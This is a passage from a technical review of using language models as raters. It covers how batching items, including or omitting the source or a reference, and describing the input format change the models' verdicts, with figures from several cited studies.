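One question was how an organism's range of tolerance relates to its optimum condition. A student wrote, "His optimum condition is in his range of tolerance", and the human grader marked this correct. The table shows the verdicts of Qwen3-4B, a small open model.

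| Where the answer appeared | Verdict | Probability of the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | CORRECT | 0.97 |
| Batch A, item 14 | PARTIAL | 1.00 |
| Batch B, item 15 | PARTIAL | 0.85 |
| Batch C, item 8 | CORRECT | 1.00 |

The verdict in batch A stayed at PARTIAL when the researchers reworded the instruction or renamed the answer labels. Because the probabilities were high, a teacher who saw only the output for batch A would have no sign that the grade was in doubt.

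Putting the texts in new random batches changed 11 to 22 percent of decisions on harm and grading in the five main models, which have 4 to 9 billion parameters. In four models with 14 to 32 billion parameters, it changed 6 to 15 percent. The table compares smaller and larger models from three families. "Small edits" is the largest of three effects, those of renaming labels, rewording the instruction and running the prompts one at a time.

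| Rater model | Harm, new batches | Harm, small edits | Grading, new batches | Grading, small edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 15.5% | 6.2% | 11.7% | 4.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 14.6% | 5.5% | 10.3% | 4.7% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 13.0% | 4.4% | 10.7% | 4.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 8.4% | 2.6% | 5.9% | 1.8% |
| GLM-4-9B | 16.2% | 6.5% | 15.6% | 8.0% |
| GLM-4-32B | 11.1% | 3.2% | 10.6% | 4.3% |

Scores from the larger Gemma and GLM models varied less than those from the smaller ones, while size made little difference for Qwen. The main experiment did not include the leading commercial models, which are far larger than any of these. Hida and colleagues' figures for GPT-5-mini suggest that commercial models' scores can vary too.

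The changes in score barely affected agreement with human labels. Xie and Alanwar measured this agreement with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen comment that people considered harmful scores higher than a randomly chosen one they did not, with ties counting as half. AUROC changed by between −0.033 and +0.010 for the five main models on the two tasks.

As with reworded instructions, a rater can make errors on different texts without making more errors overall. In *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions*, Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect with search results. They trained five raters that ranked passages almost equally well. When the passages changed order, the sets that scored above a pass mark overlapped by only 0.66 to 0.84, where 1 means identical sets.

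### Order, slot and membership

Putting an item in a new random batch changes which other items share its prompt, the order of those items, and the item's own position. Xie and Alanwar changed only some of these at a time to separate their effects.

For Qwen3-4B on harmful comments, changing the batch's membership, each comment's slot and the order of its neighbours together altered 13.1 percent of decisions, averaged over the pairs of partitions. Reordering a batch without replacing any comments altered 12.3 percent, so membership alone accounts for the other 0.8 points. Keeping each comment's slot but giving it new neighbours altered 12.4 percent, so the slot accounts for 0.7 points. Nearly all the rest comes from the order of the neighbours. Across all five models and both tasks, order accounted for 62 to 80 percent of the changed decisions and membership for at most 14 percent.

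The other texts in a batch can influence a verdict directly, because the model has read them, and through the verdicts it has already written on the earlier ones. To separate these effects, the researchers stopped the model just before it wrote a verdict and replaced part of its context. Swapping in the earlier verdicts from another batch changed 7 to 23 percent of decisions, and swapping in that batch's texts changed 9 to 26 percent. Swapping both changed 9 to 22 percent, usually less than either swap alone. Some of the effect of a single swap probably comes from the mismatch between texts and verdicts, so the single-swap figures overstate how much each influences decisions in normal use.

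The model has not yet written any verdicts when it rates the item in the first slot, so comparing that slot with later ones gives cleaner evidence for the influence of earlier verdicts. Reordering the other items changed 4.0 percent of decisions in the first slot and 9.9 to 11.8 percent in the other slots tested. This resembles the anchoring that Kapetanovic and colleagues found, except that here the earlier scores belong to other texts.

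### Why small shifts change many decisions

Xie and Alanwar explain the number of changes with a hidden score for each item. The model answers yes if the hidden score is above a cut-off. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve, the cut-off is at the median, and the batch contributes a share D of the scores' variance. Two random batches then give different decisions for this share of items:

arccos(1 − D) / π

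If D is 0.01, 4.5 percent of decisions change, even though the correlation between the hidden scores in the two batches is still 0.99. If D is 0.10, 14.4 percent change. Variance is a squared quantity, so an influence with 1 percent of the variance has a standard deviation one tenth as large as that of the scores. A shift of that size can move many items near the cut-off across it.

Because of the square root, averaging the hidden scores over four independent batches divides the batch's share of the variance by four but only halves the number of changed decisions.

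### What voting leaves

A team could rate each batch in several orders and take the majority verdict for each item. Xie and Alanwar tried this with up to nine orders. With three orders, 71 to 76 percent of the changed decisions remained, compared with 60 to 69 percent with five and 52 to 60 percent with nine. A majority vote ignores how close each score was to the cut-off, and reordering does not change which items share the prompt.

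Voting over several batches varies the texts an item is rated alongside, but the majority verdict can still differ from the verdict when the item is rated alone. A single random batch disagreed with that verdict on 10.9 to 19.8 percent of items, and the majority of fifteen batches disagreed on 8.4 to 17.8 percent. Batching therefore shifts some verdicts systematically. For example, Gemma-4-E4B flagged 49 percent of comments as harmful when rating them one at a time and 31 percent when rating them in batches.

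The verdict a model gives when it rates a text separately can be wrong. When that verdict differed from the majority verdict across fifteen batches, the majority verdict matched the human label more than half the time in four of the ten combinations of model and task.

A team that can train the model can make its scores depend less on the order of the passages. Frohmann and colleagues had a model score the same passages in two orders during training and penalized any difference between a passage's two scores. Using a single order, the trained model kept more consistent sets of passages than a model without this training did when they averaged its scores over ten orders.

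### When company helps

In *BatchEval*, Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2024) deliberately had a model rate texts together. They reasoned that people judge a text partly by comparing it with others, whereas a model that sees one text has only the criterion to go by. For example, if people score two replies 1.8 and 2.2, a model that sees them separately may give both a 2, but a model that sees them together can score the second slightly higher.

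In BatchEval, the rater model analyses ten texts and then gives each a decimal score. It does this for five rounds, and between rounds the program regroups the texts so that each new batch contains a wide range of earlier scores. A text's final score is the average of its five scores. The table gives GPT-4's average Pearson correlation with human ratings of replies in conversations.

| Layout | Correlation |
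|---|---|
| One reply per prompt, analysis before the score | 0.682 |
| Batches of similar quality | 0.671 |
| Random batches | 0.731 |
| Varied batches, whole-number scores | 0.739 |
| Varied batches, decimal scores | 0.752 |

Across four collections of texts, BatchEval's correlations were on average 10.5 percent higher than those of the best earlier methods, at 64 percent of the cost. Batching texts of similar quality gave worse results than rating each text alone. Scores in such a batch tended to drift up or down together, compared with the same texts' scores in other rounds. This drift was smallest in batches of varied quality.

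These models are now outdated, and the gain depended on the model. On another collection of conversations, GPT-3.5-Turbo's correlation rose only from 0.696 to 0.706. More recently, Xie and Alanwar also found that batching raised the AUROC of their four larger models on harmful comments by 0.011 to 0.057. These models gave many comments the same score when they rated them one at a time, and batching broke up the ties.

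BatchEval's gains are compatible with the many changed decisions because Yuan and colleagues averaged over batches and measured agreement across a whole collection. For a text with human score y and model scores s₁ to sₙ, whose average is s̄,

(s̄ − y)² = average of (sᵢ − y)² − variance of the sᵢ

Suppose people give a reply 3.0, and the model gives it 2.5 in one batch and 3.5 in another. Each score has a squared error of 0.25, the variance is also 0.25, and the model's average matches the human score. For a given average squared error, scores that vary more from batch to batch have a more accurate average. But if the pass mark is 3, the reply fails in the first batch and passes in the second, so a team that uses only one batch gets a result that depends on which batch it used.

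### When batching is acceptable

In Xie and Alanwar's third task, predicting whether a review came with at least four stars, putting the reviews in new batches changed only 2.9 to 3.9 percent of decisions. The number of stars the model wrote changed for 16 to 21 percent of reviews, but most changes did not cross the cutoff between three and four stars. The task was easy, with an AUROC of 0.96, so few reviews were close to the cutoff. Batching suits such clear cases, and also averages over large collections, provided every system's texts are rated in the same kind of batches.

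Rating texts in batches is riskier when a single text's score matters and the criterion leaves room for doubt. Keeping only the model's confident decisions gives limited protection, because 6 to 21 percent of those on harm and grading still changed between batches. Smaller batches don't help much either. With five items per prompt, 9 to 16 percent of decisions differed from those made when each item was rated alone, compared with 12 to 23 percent with fifty. A team can check for this effect in its own texts without human labels by rating a sample alone and in two random sets of batches.

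Rating texts one at a time also costs less than it used to, because many providers charge less for instructions that the model has recently processed. If the instructions have S tokens, each text has L, and the discounted price is a fraction c of the normal price, a separate rating costs as much as cS + L ordinary input tokens. In a batch of k texts with the instructions at full price, each rating costs as much as S/k + L. With S = 5,000, L = 100 and c = 0.1, a separate rating costs as much as 600 tokens, compared with 5,100 without the discount and 300 in a batch of 25. The discount applies only if the instructions come before the text and meet a minimum length, which ranges from 512 to 4,096 tokens depending on the model.

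## What changes when the model sees the source or a reference?

If the list of facts had not mentioned children, the café sentence would deserve a 5 for correctness instead of a 4. A rater model that reads only the sentence has no basis for choosing between the two scores.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives an example from RAGTruth, a collection of machine-written answers in which people marked the errors. A user had asked what it costs on average to add a second floor to a house. The system retrieved three passages and replied that the cost could not be determined from them. This reply looked careful because it declined to guess, and a rater model that checked it three times without seeing the passages found no errors. When the rater was also given the passages, it found that one of them gave a price range, starting at $100 to $300 per square foot.

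A short calculation shows the limit that such cases set. Suppose a rater flags a share f of all texts as wrong, and nothing in the texts hints at which ones are. It then flags a share f of the wrong texts and the same share of the correct ones. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of wrong texts that a rater flags and the share of correct texts that it accepts, which here is

(f + (1 − f)) / 2 = 0.5

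A strict rater and a lenient one both get 0.5, the same as guessing. Real raters can do better without the source, because some errors are visible in the text and the model learned some facts in training.

### The same model with and without the source

Kumar and colleagues measured how much seeing the source improves a model's judgments. They kept the model, instructions and scoring the same, and changed only whether the prompt included the source. In one test, three models judged 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. Balanced accuracy was between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it.

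Paying for a better model did not make up for the missing document. Claude Opus 4.8, which cost 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached 0.587 without the document, while Gemini reached 0.795 with it.

The models also had to quote the errors in 300 RAGTruth answers. The table gives their F1 scores, which are 1 when a model quotes exactly the text that people marked and 0 when it quotes none of it.

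| Rater model | Without the source | With the source |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.193 | 0.336 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.185 | 0.379 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.217 | 0.476 |

Opus again did worse without the source than Gemini did with it. But the scores with the source were still low, partly because the models flagged too much text. In answers with no errors, they flagged 25 to 57 percent of the text when they had the source and 73 to 80 percent when they didn't.

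On news summaries, seeing the article helped Gemini only by reducing false alarms. Without the article, Gemini flagged 93 percent of the sentences that contained errors, but also 80 percent of the correct ones. With the article, it flagged 84 percent of the sentences that contained errors and only 31 percent of the correct ones.

Models that rate text without a source or reference can be too generous as well as too harsh. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that models rating single responses without a reference tend to be generous, because most responses look strong in isolation. The difference probably comes from what the raters were asked to do. Kumar and colleagues gave their raters a list of error types and asked them to find errors, which encourages a model to find some. A model asked for an overall rating can give one without finding any errors.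 The figures from Kumar and colleagues therefore do not show how many points a correctness score from 1 to 5 would move if the prompt included the source.

Checking a text for internal contradictions does not replace checking it against the source. Kumar and colleagues tested a rater on answers that contradicted their sources but were internally consistent. When they gave the rater a tool that looked for contradictions within each answer, the share of errors the rater found dropped from 65 to 30 percent.

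### Where the source adds little or does harm

Showing the model the source helps most with errors that can be found only by checking the source. Before looking at the results, Kumar and colleagues sorted 49 categories of error by where the evidence for each lies. Including the source raised the share of errors found by an average of 21 percentage points when the evidence lay entirely outside the text, but lowered it by 10 points when the evidence lay entirely in the text, as with a grammatical mistake.

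Showing the model the source reduced error detection most clearly in translations from English. With the English original in the prompt, the share of professionally marked errors that Gemini found fell by 7 percentage points for German translations and 11 for Russian ones. The researchers suggest that the original leads the model to check whether the meaning carried over, in a language it handles less well. They did not test this explanation, and they used only one model.

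Raters still need the original despite that loss, because a fluent translation can have the wrong meaning. The machine translation (MT) paper *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (2026) cites experiments in which raters often failed when only the original showed which of two translations was better. The paper also distinguishes "reference-free" raters, which see the original and the translation, from "source-free" raters, which see the translation and a reference but not the original.

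Showing the model the source also does little to help with long documents. On one collection of summaries of long documents, it raised balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700, and on a collection of dialogues only from 0.614 to 0.639. Neither gain was distinguishable from zero. Kumar and colleagues think that the model could not make use of so much text. They tried two remedies on the summaries. Having the model restate the document before judging lowered balanced accuracy from 0.700 to 0.665, and showing it only selected relevant passages left accuracy about the same.

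Selecting passages worked better for answers to questions. The three source sentences closest to each claim made up 11 percent of the source. With only these sentences, the model found 91 percent of the errors, compared with 93 percent when it had the whole source. False alarms rose slightly, from 3.4 to 3.7 per error-free answer. When the researchers removed those sentences and kept the rest, false alarms nearly tripled.

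### The wrong document

A program that assembles rating prompts can attach the wrong source. Kumar and colleagues simulated this error by giving the rater the passages that belonged to a different answer, of the same length and from the same kind of task.

| Source in the prompt | Marked errors found | False alarms per error-free answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 12.4 |
| Wrong source | 76% | 20.9 |
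| Right source | 92% | 7.5 |

The rater found more of the marked errors with the wrong source than with no source because it flagged much more of the text, and some of the extra flags happened to fall on real errors. The increase therefore doesn't show that the wrong source helped.

Irrelevant text does much less damage when the right source is also included. Adding ten unrelated documents to the right one lowered the share of errors the model found from 92 to 87 percent. A team that is unsure which of several documents a text came from is therefore better off including them all than guessing.

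### A reference beside the article

Many teams already have a reference for each input, and a short reference adds less text to the prompt than a long article. Kumar and colleagues used the same news summaries to test whether a reference can replace the article or supplement it. The reference for each article was a correct summary written by a person. The figure for errors found with the reference alone can be calculated from the other two figures in its row.

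| What the rater saw beside the summary | Errors found | Correct sentences flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 80% | 0.565 |
| Reference | 95% | 85% | 0.552 |
| Article | 84% | 31% | 0.769 |
| Article and reference | 93% | 70% | 0.618 |

Showing the model only the reference worked no better than showing it neither the reference nor the article. When the model saw the reference as well as the article, it lost about three quarters of the improvement in balanced accuracy that the article alone had brought. Two further runs of each prompt that included the reference gave almost the same results.

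The researchers explain the false alarms by noting that an article has many acceptable summaries. If the reference leaves out a fact that the candidate text includes, the rater reports an error even though the article supports that fact. They suggest that the rater relies on the reference, even when the article is also in the prompt, because comparing two short texts is easier than searching a long one for the relevant passage. This is an interpretation. The measurements show only that the rater's mistakes when given both the article and the reference resembled its mistakes when given the reference alone.

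On questions with a single correct answer, the result was the opposite. Balanced accuracy was 0.645 when the rater saw only the question and the answer, 0.852 when it also saw a passage with the relevant facts, and 0.919 when it saw the reference answer instead of the passage. Showing the rater both the passage and the reference raised accuracy by 0.051 over the passage alone. Part of the reference's advantage arises simply because a correct answer repeats the reference and is easy to accept. But the rater also caught slightly more wrong answers with the reference (88 percent) than with the passage (85 percent).

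### How far these results can be trusted

Some of these figures depend on another language model. When a rater described an error in its own words, a small model decided whether the description referred to a passage that people had marked. By this method, showing the rater the source raised the share of errors it found in 400 RAGTruth answers from 65 to 91 percent. A different method counted an error as found if the rater's quotation overlapped with the marked passage. That share was 95 percent without the source and 92 percent with it, because a rater that quotes most of an answer will overlap with almost every marked passage.

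The results on news summaries, translations and the wrong document depend on this matching, but the F1 scores and the results on the 1,100 claims and single-answer questions do not. With the overlap method, too, giving the model only the reference scored slightly lower on the news summaries than giving it neither the reference nor the article. A second model repeated some of the matching. It agreed with the first on most RAGTruth decisions and was stricter on the news summaries, by about the same amount with and without the article. No person checked any of the decisions.

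The study's main comparisons held up better than its theory. Kumar and colleagues started from cybernetics, the study of how machines and organisms regulate themselves, and treated the rater as a regulator that can correct only what it has information about. They wrote down 83 predictions in advance and tested 81. Only 32 met the thresholds they had set, although 50 went in the predicted direction. Most of the quantitative predictions derived from the theory failed, including all those that used measures of information to predict results for individual texts. The predictions about the reference held, but the researchers wrote the first of them after seeing how the rater did with and without the article. They also kept the list of predictions in a private repository, so outsiders cannot verify when they wrote it.

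### Other tests of references

Older results on summaries are similar but weaker. In 2023, Wang and colleagues had ChatGPT rate texts from 0 to 100 with the source in the prompt, then added a human reference. The average Spearman correlation with human ratings fell from 0.425 to 0.402 on one collection of news summaries, from 0.504 to 0.439 on another, and from 0.507 to 0.411 on stories. With a scale of one to five stars, the reference made almost no difference. ChatGPT is now outdated as a rater, but one would expect a reference to help least with stories, since a good story can continue in many ways.

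Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* that references helped, even on summaries. They had 11 open models choose the better of two responses, with and without a reference written by GPT-4o. Adding the reference to an existing prompt, with little explanation of how to use it, raised agreement with people's choices only from 72.3 to 74.0 percent. With the researchers' own prompts, agreement rose from 73.7 percent without a reference to 79.1 percent with a reference and an explanation of how to use it. On summaries, it rose from 71.0 to 74.5 percent with the same two prompts.

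The reference also helped when the models rated each response separately from 1 to 5. Shi and colleagues counted the response with the higher score as the winner, and agreement rose from 67.8 to 73.6 percent with the reference. For GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, agreement rose only from 80.0 to 81.7 percent. Weaker models probably gained more because the reference contained things they did not know. These are all older models, and the small gain for the strongest ones suggests that current models may need references less.

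The same kind of reference can help in one study and harm in the other because the tasks differ. Shi and colleagues asked which response was better overall, and a reference shows what a good response looks like. Kumar and colleagues asked which sentences were wrong, but a fact can be correct even if the reference leaves it out. The wording of the prompt may also matter. Shi and colleagues told the rater to discourage content that goes beyond the reference. That suits a criterion that includes brevity, but in a test of correctness it would encourage the false alarms that Kumar and colleagues saw.

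Many models are good at comparing an answer with a reference answer. In *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025), 54 models and three people scored the same 1,994 answers to questions against reference answers. The scores of 36 models correlated with the human scores at 0.80 or higher, and even the small Llama 3.1 8B reached 0.800. Han and colleagues did not test the models without the references, so the result doesn't show how much the references contributed.

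### When the reference and the model disagree

A reference can help only if the model uses it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested whether models do by replacing correct reference answers with wrong ones. The rater had to mark an answer correct if it matched the reference and incorrect otherwise, even when the reference was wrong. The table shows the share of right verdicts on science questions when the replacement was a random answer of the same type.

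| Rater model | Original reference | Replaced reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |
| Qwen3 30B, with thinking | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3 30B, without thinking | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% |

The most common failure was rejecting an answer that matched the replacement reference. The drop almost disappeared when the replacement matched the model's own belief, so the models could follow the instructions. The drop was also small for facts that change quickly, about which models probably have weaker beliefs.

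Many of the replacement answers were absurd, and a human examiner might also refuse to follow an absurd answer key. When the wrong answers were plausible, 77.1 percent of GPT-4o's verdicts on the science questions were right. The failure matters in practice when the reference is right and the model is out of date. If the café has a new owner, a rater whose training data names the old one may mark a correct answer as wrong.

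With firmer instructions to follow the reference, GPT-4o's drop on the science questions with random replacements shrank from 48.7 to 34.1 percentage points. Asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 66.2 points, apparently because the reasoning gave the model's own beliefs more influence. GPT-5 and the thinking version of Qwen3 did much better, so reasoning learned in training seems to have a different effect from reasoning requested in a prompt.

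A model's own answer can act as a reference even when the prompt contains none. When Kumar and colleagues showed the rater only the answer, without the question, its balanced accuracy rose from 0.645 to 0.790. The rater rejected 54 percent of correct answers with the question and 20 percent without it. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the question led the model to form its own answer and reject any that differed, although the two prompts also differed in wording. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) had models answer each question first and use that answer as the reference. The models became better at spotting wrong answers when their own answer was right, but did worse when it was wrong.

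The opposite problem arises when the model has learned no answer in training. *Judges Follow the Reference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested raters that check the values an AI agent passes to other programs, such as a rental car's ID number, which no model could have learned in training. The raters saw only the first 1,000 characters of each search result. In 257 cases, the study placed the correct value either before or after this cutoff and always left a wrong value visible. When the correct value was visible, AUROC was between 0.92 and 1.00 for the four raters. When it was hidden, AUROC fell to between 0.40 and 0.49, because the raters scored the visible wrong value above the correct one.

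The raters treated the visible value as the expected one, whereas missing information alone would have led to uncertain ratings. Three of the four raters were also tested with the uncut search results, and their AUROC recovered to at least 0.98. Teams often shorten a source to save money, so this kind of error can easily go unnoticed.

Ma and colleagues also had a separate model read the full material and write down what the value should be, without seeing the proposed value. With this note as a reference, all four raters reached an AUROC of at least 0.98. The method suits tasks with one right value. A model-written summary would be only one of many acceptable ones, so using it as a reference would probably cause the same false alarms as the human references did for news articles.

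## Does explaining the format of the input change the score?

A rater that has the right source can still misread it. This is unlikely with a news article but easy with structured data, such as a table, a list of attributes or a set of triples. A triple states one fact in three parts: a subject, a predicate that names a relation, and an object. Suppose a program receives this triple:

> Tower A | precededBy | Tower B

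The generated sentence "Tower B came before Tower A" is correct. A rater that reads the triple from left to right as "Tower A preceded Tower B" will mark it wrong and accept the false sentence "Tower A came before Tower B".

One line describing the format could prevent this: "Each line has the form subject | predicate | object, so 'X | writtenBy | Y' means that Y wrote X." The line should raise the sentence's score for correctness but not change its score for naturalness, because the sentence reads equally well whatever the triple means. If naturalness rises too, either the rater's judgment of correctness has influenced its judgment of naturalness, or the extra line affects scores for some reason other than making the source clearer.

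The average score can hide the benefit. Suppose a rater misreads a share m of the triples, and gives 5 to every sentence it takes to be correct and 1 to every sentence it takes to be reversed. If a share c of the sentences really is correct, the average score is

1 + 4 × [c(1 − m) + (1 − c)m]

If the explanation lowers the rater's error rate m from 0.25 to 0.05, the average score rises from 3.80 to 4.44 when 90 percent of the sentences are correct. When half are correct, the average stays at 3.00, even though the rater makes a fifth as many mistakes. To detect the improvement in that case, a team needs to test the rater on sentences already known to be right or wrong.

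### What rating prompts explain

No published experiment appears to have rated the same texts with and without a description of their format, so the size of its effect on scores is unknown. The available evidence is indirect: prompts that explain more or less about the source, and some measurements of related changes.

The closest case is *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models* (2026), in which a rater answered questions about texts that six models had written from triples. The prompt introduced the source as "a sequence of one or more linearized triples", meaning triples written out one after another. For DART, one of the three datasets, the researchers changed the prompt to help the rater understand the format, but that alone doesn't show whether the scores changed. Their fluency prompt introduced only the candidate text, so a misread triple could not affect the fluency score.

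Other prompts include less explanation. *OPENLGAUGE* (Kartáč, Lango and Dušek, 2025) lists what its raters receive: a description of the task, a definition of the criterion, rules, steps for finding errors, a scale and the source. The list doesn't include an explanation of how to read the source. One of the rules does make misreadings easier to spot, because the rater has to justify any score below the maximum with at least one specific error. For example, if a rater complains that Tower A came first, a person can see at once what went wrong.

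In *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch* (Lango and Dušek, 2025), models wrote a program that turns triples into sentences. Their prompts named the subject, predicate and object and included an example. Llama 3.3 70B then rated the sentences, but its prompts mentioned "RDF triples" (RDF is a standard for storing facts as triples) without explaining them. The prompts for omissions and additions were more obviously faulty, because each contained an instruction to identify only fluency errors, followed by one to ignore fluency.

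Six experts also checked the texts that three systems wrote for 100 of the inputs, which the researchers drew at random from the WebNLG test set, a standard collection of triples. The rater's figures cover the whole test set.

| System | Omissions, rater | Omissions, people | Additions, rater | Major additions, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, trained on the task | 53% | 25% | 51% | 40% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8% | 6% | 4% | 5% |
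| Program written by GPT-4.1 | 11% | 6% | 3% | 0% |

The rater reported omissions in about twice as many of BART's texts as the experts did, far more than chance would explain. Misspelt names may be the reason. The experts had a separate category for small errors of this kind and found them in 22 percent of BART's texts, whereas the rater could only decide whether the fact was there. Misread triples are an unlikely cause, because all three systems wrote from the same triples and a rater that misread them should have been too harsh on all three.

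### Removing the words "subject" and "object"

A WebNLG study in *Ask Me Like I'm Human* (Huidrom and Belz, 2025) comes closer to testing this, though unintentionally. Three models rated texts from 17 systems on five criteria, using a scale from 0 to 100. One short prompt defined the criteria, saying that a correct text gives each predicate its proper object and introduces the subject correctly. Another prompt omitted these definitions, which contained the only mention of subjects, predicates and objects. The table gives the correlations between the systems' average scores and their average human ratings.

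| Rater model | Correctness, with definitions | Correctness, without | Fluency, with definitions | Fluency, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.93 | 0.25 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| Command R+ | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.79 |

Llama seems to have needed help with the triples. Without the definitions, its correlation collapsed for correctness and fell much less for fluency. But the definitions also explained the criteria, and "fluency" is easier to guess than "correctness" in this special sense, which could also explain the difference. Mistral did better without the definitions, and Command R+, by far the largest of the three, hardly changed. All three models are now outdated, and the results show at most that Command R+ did not need the definitions.

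Removing the definitions barely changed the average correctness score, which went from 93.2 to 93.4, but the systems' scores moved closer together. Their averages ran from 77 to 98 with the definitions and from 85 to 96 without them. As in the calculation with the towers, the average stayed steady while the rater's ability to tell good texts from bad changed.

A third prompt repeated the instructions given to the human raters, which introduced the triples only as "a piece of data". With this prompt, the average of the three models' scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.97 for correctness and 0.78 for fluency. Huidrom and Belz conclude that the human instructions worked better in all scenarios, but the short prompt with definitions had higher correlations for fluency (0.80 versus 0.78) and text structure (0.83 versus 0.76).

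Even a correlation of 0.97 doesn't rule out that the model misread some triples. The correlation compares 17 system averages, and every system wrote from the same triples. If the model reads a triple backwards, it lowers the scores of all the systems that got it right, so their order stays much the same. The human raters were crowdworkers whose instructions didn't explain the notation either, and some of them may have misread triples too. If so, a format description that corrects the model could lower its agreement with them.

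### Units and field names

Tables and attribute lists often leave out information that a reader needs. Kasner and Dušek (2024), in *Beyond Traditional Benchmarks*, built a tool called Quintd that collects fresh records from public sources, including weather forecasts, phone specifications and ice hockey results. They found that models writing from these records guessed the unit when the record didn't give one. A wind speed, for example, could be in metres per second or kilometres per hour. Kasner and Dušek therefore added units to the data. They left clear field names such as "homeTeam" unexplained, since earlier work had shown that models interpret readable names correctly.

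These choices concerned the models that wrote the texts, but the same reasoning applies to raters. If the record contains only "wind: 6.24" and the text has "6.24 km/h", no rater, however capable, can tell whether the text is right unless a note gives the unit. A note explaining "homeTeam" probably adds nothing. A note explaining "precededBy" falls somewhere between, because the word is readable but the rater still has to get the order of the two towers right.

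GPT-4 and human annotators marked the wrong words in 2,000 texts that four older models had written from Quintd records. Their error counts had a correlation of 0.93 when averaged over each kind of data, 0.52 for single texts and only 0.26 for single words. Each side marked about a fifth of all words, but they gave the same error label to only 6 percent. (Independent marking at the same rates would produce about 2 percent.)

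Part of this disagreement may come from the format. The annotators checked the texts against charts and tables the researchers had made, whereas GPT-4 worked from text. Each rainfall figure in the forecasts covers a three-hour step. Llama 2 turned one such figure into "The rain will last for 3 hours", which the human annotator marked as impossible to check and GPT-4 marked as misleading. Mistral wrote of "a 3-hour precipitation of 1.06mm" for the same day. GPT-4 accepted this, but the human annotator again marked it as impossible to check, perhaps because the chart did not show which period the figure covered, in which case the annotator needed a description of the format more than GPT-4 did.

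Current models make far fewer errors when writing from the same data, so it matters more that the rater reads the data correctly. In *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro found an average of 0.68 errors in each text by GPT-4.1, of which 0.47 were statements it could not check against the data. In texts by the small Qwen3-1.7B, it found an average of 2.31 errors, of which 0.53 were statements it could not check. Most of the errors reported in GPT-4.1's texts were therefore of a kind that a rater would also report if it had overlooked or misunderstood a field.

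*TABVERSE* (2026) tested how well models read tables, not how they rate text. With images of tables, a more explicit prompt made the largest difference on tasks that depend on row and column numbers, such as finding the first cell. The models often confused the header with the rows of data, or counted rows differently. On one lookup task, though, some models did better with the less explicit prompt. Among text formats, HTML was often the most reliable, while LaTeX and Markdown were less stable for some models. A rater that checks a sentence against a table also has to find the right cell, but a small error that would make an exact answer wrong may not change its score.

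### The layout of the source and the stated requirements

In their study comparing raters with and without the source, Kumar and colleagues also varied how the prompt presented the source. The raters scored answers to questions, and the sources were ordinary prose, so the results show how much presentation can matter but not how well models read triples.

One experiment with 166 answers crossed several choices about the prompt, including whether it contained the question, the source, and a list of requirements defining what counts as an error. Kumar and colleagues calculated each item's contribution as a Shapley value, which is the effect of adding the item, averaged over every order in which the items could be added. Stating the requirements removed 3.59 false alarms per error-free answer. Including the source accounted for the entire gain in errors found, 32 percentage points. Including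 the question improved neither false alarms nor errors found. They did this analysis after a broader prediction about the same experiment had failed, so the result needs to be replicated.

Stated requirements made the rater more selective about what it reported but did not help it find more errors. A format description should do both, because a rater that reads a triple backwards will flag a correct sentence and miss the error in a wrong one. But more detail can also increase false alarms. On a test of instruction following, a list of 25 types of error helped the rater find 7.7 percentage points more of the errors but raised its false-alarm rate by 19 points.

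Kumar and colleagues numbered the sentences of the source and required a citation for each reported error. Together, these changes cut false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer, while the share of errors found fell by only half a point. The citation may account for more of the improvement than the numbering, since models answering questions gained little from receiving the facts as a numbered list. For triples, a citation would also show which line the rater had misread.

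Kumar and colleagues found that a rater does almost as well when it sees only the most relevant sentences of a prose source. Tables are harder to shorten safely, because a program that picks out the relevant rows must also keep the header and units, or the remaining numbers lose their meaning.

The largest change came from an unusual layout. A small program linked each claim in an answer to sentences in the source and recorded whether they supported or contradicted it. When the researchers gave the rater these links as text, it found 98 percent of the errors, compared with 93 percent with the full source, but raised 5.5 times as many false alarms, or about 18 per error-free answer. The rater may have misinterpreted the layout or relied on wrong links from the program, and the experiment does not separate these explanations.

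### Two words about the language

The clearest evidence that a small piece of context can change a model's ratings comes from Siew, Chang and Wong (2025). *Investigating the Effects of Valence, Arousal, Concreteness, and Humor* asked GPT-4o to rate 283 words and short phrases from colloquial Singapore English, such as "suay", which means unlucky. One prompt asked for a rating of "the following word/multi-word expression". The other differed only in adding "Singapore English" before "word" in the two places where the prompt mentioned the item. The table shows the Pearson correlations between GPT-4o's ratings and those of Singaporean students.

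| Quality | General prompt | "Singapore English" added |
|---|---|---|
| Valence (how pleasant) | 0.40 | 0.76 |
| Arousal (how exciting) | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| Concreteness | 0.29 | 0.66 |
| Humour | 0.18 | 0.33 |

The longer prompt did not define any of the words. GPT-4o must already have had some information about many of them, and the label helped it use that information. A format description would have to work the same way for a model that can generally interpret triples but misjudges a particular one. The label also gave the model information that the students had, namely that the expressions came from Singapore English. The students rated "your head" the funniest item, but a reader who took it for ordinary English would see no joke.

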